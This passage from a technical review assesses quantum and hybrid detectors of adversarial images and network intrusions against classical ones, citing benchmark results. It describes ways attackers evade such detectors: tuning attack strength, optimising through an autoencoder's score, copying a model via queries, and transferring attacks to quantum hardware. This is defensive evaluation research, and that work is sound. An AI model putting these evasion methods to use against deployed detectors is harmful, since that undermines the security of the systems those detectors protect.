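Here n is the number of qubits, μ is the lowest error rate among the classifiers, and ε is a distance between the quantum operations that prepare the inputs, not a change in pixels. The number of classifiers appears only inside the logarithm, so with μ = 2 percent and R = ½, going from one classifier to eight raises the required ε by only 18 percent.

The theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over all possible quantum states, but encoded photographs are far from evenly spread. It also covers only quantum classifiers. A quantum classifier and a convolutional network differ more than two quantum circuits do, so fooling both might take a larger perturbation than the formula suggests.

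### Slipping past an autoencoder

QAE++ has a weakness that an attacker can exploit without computing any new gradient. Its flag responds to the strength of the attack, so a weaker attack may get more wrong labels through. The counts that Andrews and colleagues report for MNIST, with the 100-layer classifier, allow a direct check:

| FGSM strength | Images accepted with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 18.7% |
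| 0.05 | 24.7% |
| 0.10 | 32.6% |
| 0.15 | 37.7% |
| 0.20 | 30.3% |
| 0.25 | 16.0% |
| 0.30 | 6.3% |

An attacker limited to a strength of 0.30 would do best, among these strengths, to use 0.15. At 0.30, QAE++ accepts fewer wrong labels than it does on clean images. Tramèr's definition covers every perturbation up to ε, so at most 62.3 percent of the MNIST images are safe at 0.30, while Andrews and colleagues report an accuracy of 78.06 percent at that strength. The implied classifier would be right on at most 62 percent of digits at 0.15, which would be unremarkable for such an easy dataset, so the QAE++ results are at least plausible by this check.

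A more determined attacker would include the encoding fidelity in the function the attack minimises. With amplitude encoding, the fidelity is a ratio of two quadratic expressions in the pixel values, and its gradient is no harder to compute than a classifier's. The other half of the QAE++ score, the gap between the two largest outputs, also adds little protection, because attacks designed to produce a confident wrong answer already widen it.

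Having to keep the fidelity high could still make the attack harder, because the attacker must stay close to the subspace that the autoencoder preserves, where changes look like mixtures of ordinary digits. The attacker might then need larger or more visible perturbations, as some of the classical detectors required to a small extent on MNIST. Measuring this effect would require running the attack, and Andrews and colleagues appear to have attacked only the classifier.

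The closest published evidence comes from a classical autoencoder placed in front of a partly quantum classifier. In *Q-MALDetect*, El Maouaki, Izen and colleagues (2026) trained the classifier, a convolutional network feeding a four-qubit circuit, to recognise Linux malware from images of a program's bytes. They collected 1,300 programs and set aside 100 malicious ones for attacks. The autoencoder purifies the image without flagging anything, but the attacker in these tests knew about it and computed gradients through the whole system.

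| Attack | No defence | With autoencoder | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the byte picture, ε = 0.01 | 52.3% | 27.3% | 5.7% |
| Harmless instructions added to the program | 32.9% | 39.7% | 9.0% |

The table gives the share of initially recognised malware that passed as benign after each attack. For the second attack, it counts only programs that could be rebuilt in a valid form. The autoencoder halved PGD's success rate, so this kind of defence can help somewhat even against an informed attacker. But PGD changes bytes freely and may break the program. The autoencoder made the second attack, which preserves what the program does, more successful.

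El Maouaki and colleagues suggest this happens because the autoencoder gives more influence to the program's code section, where the attacker adds instructions. A standard method for locating the parts of a picture that most influence its label assigned the code section 35.2 percent of the influence without the autoencoder and 45.7 percent with it. The share rose by a similar amount in a second version of the attack, from 29.8 to 37.2 percent. The researchers do not present this as proof of the cause, and the size of the increase is uncertain because the test used 100 programs and three training runs. Any quantum autoencoder used outside image recognition would face the same difficulty, because a limit on the change per pixel is a poor measure of what an attacker can do to a program or a payment record.

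### Optimising against a kernel score

The kernel detector is the only one of the three proposals whose own score has been attacked in published work. Tscharke and colleagues used PGD to almost completely reverse its ranking of normal and anomalous inputs. Their attack did not have to meet the second of the three conditions, fooling a separate classifier. Adding that condition would make the attacker's task harder, but it is unlikely to make the score reliable, because very small changes already degraded it on most datasets.

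### Attackers without a quantum computer

At the sizes studied so far, attackers don't need a quantum computer, so the fact that few own one offers little protection. West and colleagues and Andrews and colleagues simulated their own circuits on ordinary computers, and an attacker with the circuit and its parameters could do the same.

Until recently, it was less clear whether attacks built in a noiseless simulation still work on a noisy quantum computer. Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*. They trained a four-qubit classifier with 24 adjustable angles to separate normal network traffic from a flood of malicious requests. The classifier received four numbers per connection, compressed from 78, and correctly classified 92.2 percent of test connections.

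They then took 50 malicious connections that the simulated classifier recognised, altered each one with FGSM at two strengths, and ran the originals and the altered versions on IBM's Fez processor with 1,024 shots each:

| Largest change, as a share of each feature's range | Success in simulation | Success on IBM Fez | 95% interval on Fez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 30% | 28% | 17–42% |
| 15.9% | 70% | 74% | 60–84% |

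The processor correctly classified all 50 unaltered connections, so hardware errors alone do not explain the failures. Preparing the circuit for the chip had raised the number of two-qubit gates from 12 to between 27 and 42, yet the attacks still worked without any adjustment, so the hardware offered no visible protection. With only 50 samples, the confidence intervals are wide, and Ajmal and colleagues point out that deeper circuits, where more noise builds up, might behave differently. Because the classifier was also the detector in this experiment, any attack that fooled it also evaded detection.

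An attacker who lacks the parameters can build a surrogate. Nowmi and colleagues describe attacks on quantum models in the cloud in which the attacker submits inputs, records the answers and trains a local copy on them. The copy can be classical. A detector that returns only "accepted" or "flagged" instead of a score reveals less per query, which slows the copying but does not prevent it.

Circuits with too many qubits to simulate would hinder an attacker more, but the attacker could still rent a quantum computer. Ajmal and colleagues ran their experiments on one through IBM's cloud service.

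### Costly, vanishing and random gradients

Azimi, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *QShield*, argue that a quantum component also protects a classifier by making attacks slower to compute. QShield is a hardened classifier, not a detector. It passes features from a convolutional network through a one-layer quantum circuit, then combines the predictions of the network and the circuit. Building one PGD example on MNIST took 0.0014 seconds against the convolutional network alone and 0.22 seconds, about 157 times as long, against the version of QShield with the most entangling gates.

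Despite that large ratio, an attacker who needs 0.22 seconds per digit could still make about 16,000 adversarial digits an hour on the modest graphics card that Azimi and colleagues used. The slowest attack took about ten seconds per image. One attack, DeepFool, was faster on MNIST against this version of QShield than against the plain network.

Azimi and colleagues warn that the times come from simulating quantum circuits on ordinary hardware and do not predict running times on a quantum computer. QShield also slows the defender, taking about 100 times as long to train and test as the classical models.

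On real hardware, the attacker would have to estimate gradients from measurements. If each pixel sets the angle of a gate, two runs of the circuit at shifted angles give the derivative for that pixel. With 784 pixels and 1,000 shots per run, one gradient takes about 1.6 million shots. At the speed of Montalbano and Banchi's IBM run, that would take about 23 minutes, and a ten-step PGD attack would take just under four hours. This is slow but possible, and the time grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

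In many large quantum circuits, the gradient shrinks exponentially as qubits are added, a problem known as a barren plateau. This could hinder an attacker who relies on gradients, but it hinders the defender first, because training the detector also requires them. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers* (Dowling, West and colleagues, 2024) notes that the known ways of avoiding barren plateaus lead to circuits that ordinary computers can simulate. If that pattern holds, an attacker can simulate any detector that the defender can train.

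Flat outputs do not make a classifier safe, because a tiny change can flip the label when the output is close to zero, as with concentrated kernels. Earlier theoretical work, which Dowling and colleagues cite, concluded from this that perturbations of order 1/2ⁿ could be enough to change an n-qubit classifier's label on typical random states.

The randomness of measurement offers little protection either. A detector averages many shots, and the attacker can optimise the average. If the estimate of a fidelity score has a standard error of 0.005, an input whose true score lies 0.01 on the clean side of the threshold passes about 98 percent of the time, so the attacker needs only a small safety margin. Fewer shots would make the detector less predictable but would also make it flag more clean images by chance.

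All these hopes concern how hard it is to find an adversarial example, not whether one exists. Classical research has long made this distinction. Azimi and colleagues recall that Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that relied on hiding the gradient and defeated seven of them by adapting the attack. Hiding a model's gradient stops an attacker who follows that gradient, but an attacker can still use a surrogate model or search by trial and error.

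When an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds where gradient attacks fail, the defense may be hiding its gradient. QShield does not show this pattern, so some of its robustness may be real. The Square attack, which uses only the model's outputs, succeeded on 1 to 3 percent of CIFAR-10 images against QShield, compared with 19 to 31 percent against the classical models.

Other results are less convincing. The reported 89 percent reduction in the success of Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST comes from runs with at most five iterations per search step. Stopping an attack that early can make a model look robust when the attack only needed more iterations. Azimi and colleagues also used standard attacks from software libraries without adapting them to QShield.

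### Guarantees against an attacker who knows everything

Dowling and colleagues offer better protection than a hidden gradient, because their theorems hold even if the attacker knows the circuit completely. They assume that the attacker can change only the classical data before the circuit encodes it. The classifier has two classes, and its output y lies between −1 and 1. The sign of y gives the label, and its absolute value, the margin, shows how clear the decision is.

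The first theorem covers weak perturbations tailored to one input. The label cannot change as long as the trace distance between the clean and perturbed states is less than |y|/2. For two classes, this is the same condition as the simpler guarantee by Weber and colleagues. What Dowling and colleagues add is an estimate of how far the state moves when an attacker changes each of N features by up to ε:

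- With amplitude encoding, the state moves by an amount proportional to ε, whatever the number of features.
- With encodings that use features as gate angles, it moves by an amount proportional to ε√N, so the guarantee is useful only for ε below about 1/√N. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, that is about 0.036.

The guarantee is weak if y is close to zero. Dowling and colleagues argue that a well-trained classifier will have large margins on new inputs, provided the inputs come from the same source as the training data and there are enough training examples for the number of gates.

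The second theorem concerns local attacks, which change only a few features but by any amount. Amplitude encoding limits the effect of these attacks, because changing a few entries out of many barely changes the state. With angle encodings, changing one feature can make the state entirely different. The classifier is then protected only if its circuit does not scramble, meaning that it does not quickly spread information from one qubit across all the others. The proof also assumes that encoded inputs resemble random quantum states, which Dowling and colleagues admit will not hold in general. There is evidence that trained circuits tend to scramble, so this protection is probably missing in many practical cases.

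The third theorem deals with universal attacks, where one fixed change flips the label of every input. With angle encodings, an attacker can only rotate each qubit separately. If the circuit is chaotic, a stricter condition than scrambling, no combination of these rotations comes close to an ideal universal attack. The proof covers only attacks that reverse the sign of y and keep its size. For universal attacks in general, the claim is a conjecture supported by simulations.

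In those simulations, Dowling and colleagues trained an attacker on 32,000 inputs and tested it on 10,000 others. With random circuits of more than six qubits, the attack became no better than a random perturbation as the depth grew. The attacker did better on the digits 0 and 1, though its success also fell with depth. Dowling and colleagues note that a very shallow circuit can separate these digits accurately, so there would be little reason to build a deep one.

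An attacker can tailor the perturbation to each input, so the first theorem matters more here than protection against universal attacks. If the quantum classifier labels an image correctly, with a large enough margin for the theorem's guarantee to hold at ε, no perturbation up to ε can change that label. Any such perturbation that fools the classical network therefore makes the two labels differ, and the disagreement rule flags it even if the attacker knows both networks perfectly.

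For the typical MNIST digit used earlier, this would require the classifier to give the correct label a probability of just under 80 percent at a strength of 0.1, and 65 percent at 0.05. Published quantum classifiers for ten classes are much less decisive, as the small gaps in the QAE++ experiments showed.

The same limit is a disadvantage for detectors based on a score, because a perturbation that barely changes the encoded state also barely changes a fidelity or kernel value.

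Ajmal and colleagues found some experimental evidence that margins matter. They compared two classifiers with the same circuit. Their main classifier had a median margin of 0.54 on correctly recognised malicious connections, while the second had a median margin of 0.07 and an accuracy of 86.8 percent. Changing each feature by 1.6 percent of its range made the second classifier miss 48.9 percent of the malicious connections it had recognised. The main classifier missed none, even when the change was twice as large. However, the two classifiers were also trained differently, and a further experiment did not establish whether the margin or the training method explained the result.

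When Ajmal and colleagues retrained the classifier with increasing simulated depolarising noise, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point, but the median margin also fell, from 0.54 to 0.06, and the success rate of FGSM rose from 33 to 53 percent. The intervals for the two success rates overlap slightly, so the rise is likely but not certain. The results do not support the idea that noise protects a detector.

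The direct attacks by Nowmi and colleagues show how little robustness a quantum classifier may have without such a guarantee. They measured the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps under attack. These are their PGD results on MNIST, with two-layer quantum circuits on nine qubits:

| Attack strength | Classical network | Quantum, angle encoding | Quantum, amplitude encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
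| 0.01 | 98% | 48% | 27% |
| 0.10 | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| 0.15 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The poor result for amplitude encoding does not contradict the first theorem, which covers only a label read directly from the measurement. Nowmi and colleagues pass the qubit readings through a trained classical layer, which can magnify small differences. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the quantum models because their inputs were heavily compressed and the classical network's were not, so the same ε may not represent the same change.

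Nowmi and colleagues found one exception, on a 23-class Android malware dataset. Under a PGD attack of strength 0.10, the two-layer circuit with angle encoding kept 31 percent of its clean accuracy, while the classical network kept 10 percent. But the circuit's clean accuracy was 49.8 percent, compared with 95.9 percent for the classical network. Under attack, the circuit classified about 15 percent of the programs correctly and the classical network about 10 percent.

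## Whether the quantum part improves on classical detectors

Classical detectors also raise false alarms and fail against adaptive attacks, so these weaknesses alone do not determine whether a quantum circuit is worth adding. That depends on whether a detector works better with the circuit than with a classical component in its place.

### What a fair comparison requires

The quantum and classical detectors should be tested on the same clean images and attacks, at the same false-positive rate. For the disagreement rule, this means setting the classical detector to flag 22.7 percent of clean FMNIST images as well, then comparing true-positive rates. Both detectors also need the same tuning effort, since a poorly tuned classical baseline makes almost any quantum model look good. Each detector needs its own adaptive attack, because an attack built for one is often less effective against the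 other.

Winning under these conditions would still not show that the circuit was responsible, since most quantum detectors contain classical parts that could explain the result. To find out, one has to replace the quantum part and leave everything else unchanged:

| Quantum part | Classical replacement |
|---|---|
| Quantum classifier in the disagreement rule | A second classical network with similar clean accuracy |
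| Quantum autoencoder with amplitude encoding | Principal component analysis that keeps the same number of dimensions and does not subtract the average picture |
| Quantum kernel | A tuned RBF kernel on the same features |

Micah and colleagues made roughly the third comparison on malware traffic and found no evidence that quantum effects caused their kernel's lead. West and colleagues did not try a second classical network. Andrews and colleagues compared QAE++ with a much larger classical autoencoder, which had no means of flagging inputs.

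### What a large benchmark found

In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) tested 12 influential quantum models on 160 small datasets, though not every model on every dataset. They searched extensively for good settings and simulated circuits of up to 18 qubits. Ordinary support vector machines and simple neural networks did better overall than the quantum models, even though they were not the best classical models available. Quantum models with amplitude encoding, which the disagreement rule and QAE++ also use, performed particularly poorly. Almost all the quantum models did badly on the task that Bowles and colleagues considered the simplest, in which a flat boundary separates the two classes.

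They also removed the entanglement from several models, and most performed about as well or better without it. An ordinary computer can simulate a circuit without entanglement at any size, because it can track each qubit separately. A quantum model that works just as well without entanglement is therefore no reason to build a quantum computer. Hybrid models also performed much like the classical models they were built around.

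These results contrast with the published literature. Bowles and colleagues examined 55 papers on quantum machine learning that used the word "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40 percent reported a quantum model beating a classical one, and only three reported the opposite. Selective publication could produce much of this imbalance without any dishonesty. Suppose quantum designs have an average accuracy of 0.55 and classical ones 0.65. If 100 researchers each tried 20 quantum designs and published only their best, the published quantum models would average 0.74, given a realistic amount of variation between designs.

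Bowles and colleagues also criticise the many quantum studies that shrink MNIST digits so far that the task changes. At 4 by 4 pixels, about 70 percent of the test images also appear in the training set. The two main image detectors avoid this problem by using all the pixels, so their classifiers can be compared with known results. A simple fully connected network misclassifies about 1.4 percent of MNIST digits, compared with 8.4 percent for QVC500 and about 19 percent for the 100-layer classifier in QAE++.

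Later work in network security has mostly reached similar conclusions. *How Quantum Is the Advantage?* (Gillani, Baig and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Bellante and colleagues traced an apparent quantum advantage to regularisation. It also cites a 2026 study by Bhatnagar and colleagues in which combinations of classical models remained ahead.

### A classical detector that rounds pixels to primes

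Research on classical detectors has moved on considerably since Carlini and Wagner broke ten of them. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, present a detector developed at Fujitsu. It compares two versions of the same picture:

1. An image classifier converts the picture into a list of features.
2. Separately, the detector multiplies each pixel by 10ᵏ, drops the decimals and moves to the prime number just below or just above. A secret bit for each pixel decides which. With k = 2, a pixel of 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41.
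3. For each version, the detector finds the known images that lie closest. An attack moves the picture towards a wrong class in the feature version but should change its neighbours much less in the rounded one.
4. The detector measures the mismatch between the two neighbourhoods, mainly with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. This compares the pattern of distances within each group, so the two versions need no common coordinates.
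5. A support vector machine, trained on clean and attacked images, makes the decision from six such measures.

On CIFAR-10, with an ε of 0.016 or 0.031 for most of the gradient attacks, it gave these results:

| Attack | True-positive rate | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 97.4% | 1.6% |
| PGD | 97.2% | 1.6% |
| FGSM | 96.9% | 0.9% |
| Square | 96.7% | 1.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 73.0% | 1.6% |

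The last column follows from the overall accuracies that Kaul and colleagues report, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images. A false-positive rate of 1.6 percent is still too high where attacks are rare. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, about 6 percent of flagged inputs would be attacks.

After training on only FGSM and PGD, the detector correctly classified 93.5 to 97.5 percent of inputs in tests with four attacks it had not been trained on. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its accuracy was between 95.6 and 97.8 percent.

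FMNIST allows a rough comparison with the quantum detectors. The Fujitsu detector classified 95.5 percent of inputs correctly against FGSM at 0.031. If half the inputs were attacked, its true-positive rate was at least 91 percent. QAE++ flagged only 2.7 percent of FGSM images at 0.10, more than three times that strength. The gap is very large, although the attacks targeted different classifiers and QAE++ had the disadvantage of training only on clean images.

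Kaul and colleagues also tested MagNet, a 2017 detector that relies on a classical autoencoder, on the same FMNIST images. It was right about 51 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Weak attacks therefore defeat classical autoencoders too, so QAE++ probably does poorly against them because it uses compression as the score, not because it uses qubits.

The Fujitsu detector depends heavily on its secret bits. It detected 84 to 90 percent of attacks when the attacker knew everything about it except those bits. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell to 76 percent when the attacker also knew half the bits, and to 55 percent, which Kaul and colleagues describe as close to chance, when the attacker knew all of them. The proofs behind the word "provable" rest on assumptions about how the network's features respond to small changes, and they evidently do not guarantee protection against a fully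 informed attacker.

Kaul and colleagues ran the kind of replacement test that the quantum detectors lack. When they used evenly spaced levels instead of primes, accuracy fell from 94 to 62 percent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that accuracy hardly changed for any k from 3 to 8. At k = 8, rounding to a prime moves a pixel by about two millionths at most, so the rounded picture is practically the original. Replacing the primes can hardly matter at that setting unless the evenly spaced levels were coarse enough to damage the picture.

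### Students that imitate a teacher

A detector from Leiden University is a closer match for QAE++ because it needs no adversarial examples for training. Rojas's master's thesis, *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (2025), adapts a method that factories use to find defective products. Ten small "student" networks learn to reproduce the features that a "teacher" network, a ResNet18 image classifier, computes from clean images. An attack changes the teacher's features in ways that were absent from the students' training, so the students reproduce them poorly. The score combines the students' average error with how much their outputs differ from one another. Rojas used some FGSM images to choose between versions of the trained students, but says that this step is optional.

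Rojas measured the area under the curve only up to a false-positive rate of 20 percent, since higher rates are useless in practice. A perfect detector scores 0.2 and guessing scores 0.02. The table gives the results for PGD at 0.031, alongside those of the older Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's features lie from those typical of its class:

| Images | Values per image | Classifier accuracy under attack | Leiden detector | Mahalanobis detector |
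|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 99.1% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 3.4% | 0.185 | 0.157 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.4% | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0% | 0.023 | 0.154 |

On MNIST, the Leiden detector perfectly separated clean images from attacked ones even at an attack strength of 0.016, which hardly affected the classifier. QAE++ missed practically every MNIST attack at 0.05, about three times that strength.

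The lower rows show that success on MNIST says little about performance on larger images. The method that was perfect on digits did little better than guessing on ImageNet photographs, which have 192 times as many values. The disagreement test and QAE++ used at most 1,024 values per image, and the kernel detectors used far fewer. These tests are all far below the scale at which classical detectors are now compared.

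Rojas also ran an attack that aimed to fool the classifier and the detector together, with an ε of 0.1 and the detectors set to a 10 percent false-positive rate. On MNIST it failed against all the detectors tested, partly because the classifier is hard to fool at that ε. On SVHN it succeeded about 20 percent of the time against the Leiden detector and almost always against the others. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it mostly succeeded against every detector. The attack took only 20 steps from a single starting point, so using more steps or starting points would probably make it succeed more often.

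A quantum detector that withstood a fully informed attacker on photographs would improve on classical detectors. No published quantum detector has been tested this way.

### A four-qubit lead in network security

The most carefully controlled comparisons of quantum and classical detectors come from network and power-system security, where the detectors look for intrusions rather than adversarial perturbations.

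Gillani and colleagues compared simulated hybrid quantum circuits and quantum kernels with five tuned classical models on four network traffic datasets. In their main test, every model received the same eight numbers per connection. The best classical model had a higher F1 score than the leading eight-qubit quantum model on all four datasets. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct.

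One result, however, favored a quantum-classical hybrid. On NSL-KDD, whose official test set includes 17 kinds of attack absent from the training data, the four-qubit hybrid caught 51.7 percent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A random forest, the best classical model by this measure, caught 46.7 percent. Detectors have to work at low false-positive rates, so that is the right place to look for an advantage.

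The lead is fragile, though. It remains statistically significant after one standard correction for multiple comparisons but not after the stricter Holm correction, and the quantum results come from only three training runs. Versions with eight and twelve qubits caught 41.1 and 34.6 percent, well below the random forest. The selection effect that Bowles and colleagues describe could plausibly explain why one of several sizes won. Across 108 comparisons on NSL-KDD, 13 significantly favoured a quantum model and 27 a classical one.

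Gillani and colleagues consider another result more robust. A quantum kernel ranked attacks above normal traffic better than a random-feature kernel, a classical approximation that takes little compute. Their areas under the precision–recall curve were 0.924 and 0.849 respectively, and the difference remains significant even after the strict correction. But the random-feature kernel was a fairly weak baseline, since a classical neural network with about as many parameters as one of the hybrid circuits reached 0.944 on the same measure.

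### No lead in power systems

In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), Islam and Shihavuddin compared two kinds of quantum model with six kinds of classical model, giving them the same number of tuning trials. The main data came from a laboratory model of a power grid under cyberattack. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for normal records. Guessing scores about 0.50. With eight features, the best quantum kernel scored 0.564, while XGBoost, a classical method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.597. No quantum model came out ahead with any encoding, number of qubits or other setting.

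The benchmark included artificial labels designed to suit each quantum kernel, to check that the test could detect a quantum advantage at all. With these labels, the quantum kernels won in all eight configurations. Few benchmarks include such a check, and it makes the negative result on the real labels considerably more convincing.

The simulated quantum models were also slow. A variational classifier took about 1,900 times as long per input as logistic regression, and the two quantum kernels took about 31,000 and 75,000 times as long. These figures are for simulation and don't show how fast the models would run on a quantum computer, but they matter to anyone who wants to use such a detector now.

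An attack might flood an operator with false alarms or trigger almost no alarms. Islam and Shihavuddin set four classical detectors to raise alarms on about 1 percent of normal records, then used an attack built on a neural network. Three detectors, including XGBoost, began to flag 92 to 94 percent of normal records. The fourth, a random forest, raised almost no alarms and caught only 1 percent of the attacks. When its threshold allowed 5 percent false alarms, it flooded the operator too. The experiment did not test quantum detectors, but any of them could fail in either way.

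### How the evaluation decides the result

The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. Classical models have the better overall scores in both. The four-qubit hybrid leads only at one false-positive rate on one collection, and its F1 (0.759) is slightly below the random forest's (0.764). The power-system comparison relies mainly on macro-F1, which would not show a lead at a single false-positive rate.

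Islam and Shihavuddin identify seven testing choices that each changed a result while the kinds of model stayed the same. One of the most important is how to divide the data. Under the usual random split, 46 percent of test records had a near-copy in the training data, and the best classical model scored 0.905. When they kept whole files out of training, it scored 0.594. The comparison between quantum and classical models also became much less clear, with the leader changing on 7 of 20 ways of dividing the files. Scaling the inputs differently roughly halved XGBoost's lead over the best quantum kernel with eight features.

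The choice of attack had an even larger effect. Under an attack transferred from a neural network, the quantum kernel kept 89 percent of its score, the most of any model, but the remaining score was no better than guessing. Under an attack built on the quantum kernel, it kept 2 percent. A classical RBF kernel kept 24 percent under the same kind of attack.

The disagreement rule relies on attacks transferring in only one direction, but such an asymmetry can result from a badly fitted model. Islam and Shihavuddin at first found that attacks built on a neural network did 4.6 times as much damage to a quantum classifier as attacks built on the quantum classifier did to the network. The network was badly fitted and labelled nearly everything an attack, so a perturbation had few correct answers to spoil. After a proper fit, the ratio was 0.9. The quantum classifiers in the Melbourne experiments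 were far better than guessing, so poor fitting can't account for their whole asymmetry. But they were less accurate than the classical networks, and repeating the transfer tests with equally accurate models would show how much the difference in accuracy contributed.

### What ten simulated qubits can contribute

The state of ten qubits consists of 1,024 amplitudes, which an ordinary computer can easily store and update. West et al. and Andrews et al. both obtained their results by simulating qubits in this way. A classical computer has therefore already done whatever those detectors can do, and an error-free quantum computer could at best reproduce it. Encoding an image cannot add information to it, so the only possible benefits are a better score or a way to obtain one with less computation.

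This objection also applies to larger pictures under amplitude encoding. The number of amplitudes is always less than twice the number of pixel values, so the memory needed to simulate the state grows only in proportion to the picture's size. An ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values fits in 18 qubits, the size of the largest circuits that Bowles and colleagues simulated. For ten qubits, a computer can work even faster by multiplying all the gates of a trained circuit together once into a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix. Processing each picture then takes one or two million multiplications, fewer than the number of gates a quantum computer would need just to load the picture for 2,000 shots.

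The same objection applies to the four-qubit model's lead in network security. Gillani and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, and four qubits have only 16 amplitudes. They call for a test on real quantum hardware to tell a quantum effect from an artefact of simulation, but hardware that works correctly would give the same answers as the simulation. Repeating the experiment with more training runs and on new traffic would be more informative. If the lead persists, network operators could use the model without a quantum computer.

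A quantum circuit can still be a useful design for a classical model. QAE++ has the strongest case for this, because its autoencoder has 120 parameters while the classical one has 91,424. Having fewer parameters can reduce overfitting and the need for training data, as the particle-physics autoencoder that learned from ten collisions suggests. The saving in storage hardly matters, since 91,424 parameters take less than 400 kilobytes at ordinary precision. The computation needed to run the circuit depends on the number of gates and shots, not the number of parameters.

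The small number of parameters may also have nothing to do with quantum physics. The 120 angles generate a large table of numbers according to a fixed pattern, and a classical model can use the same pattern or another equally compact one. The classical autoencoder was simply a large network. A fairer test would train the quantum autoencoder, a classical one with about 120 parameters, and principal component analysis on the same sets of clean images, both small and large. It would then compare how many attacks each flags at the same false-positive rate.

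A quantum computer would be needed only for circuits that ordinary computers cannot simulate, such as strongly entangling circuits with one qubit for each of several hundred pixels. In those circuits, kernel values also concentrate and gradients tend to vanish, so a detector of that size might not be trainable. Even if it were, it would still have to beat classical detectors that already work on full-size photographs.
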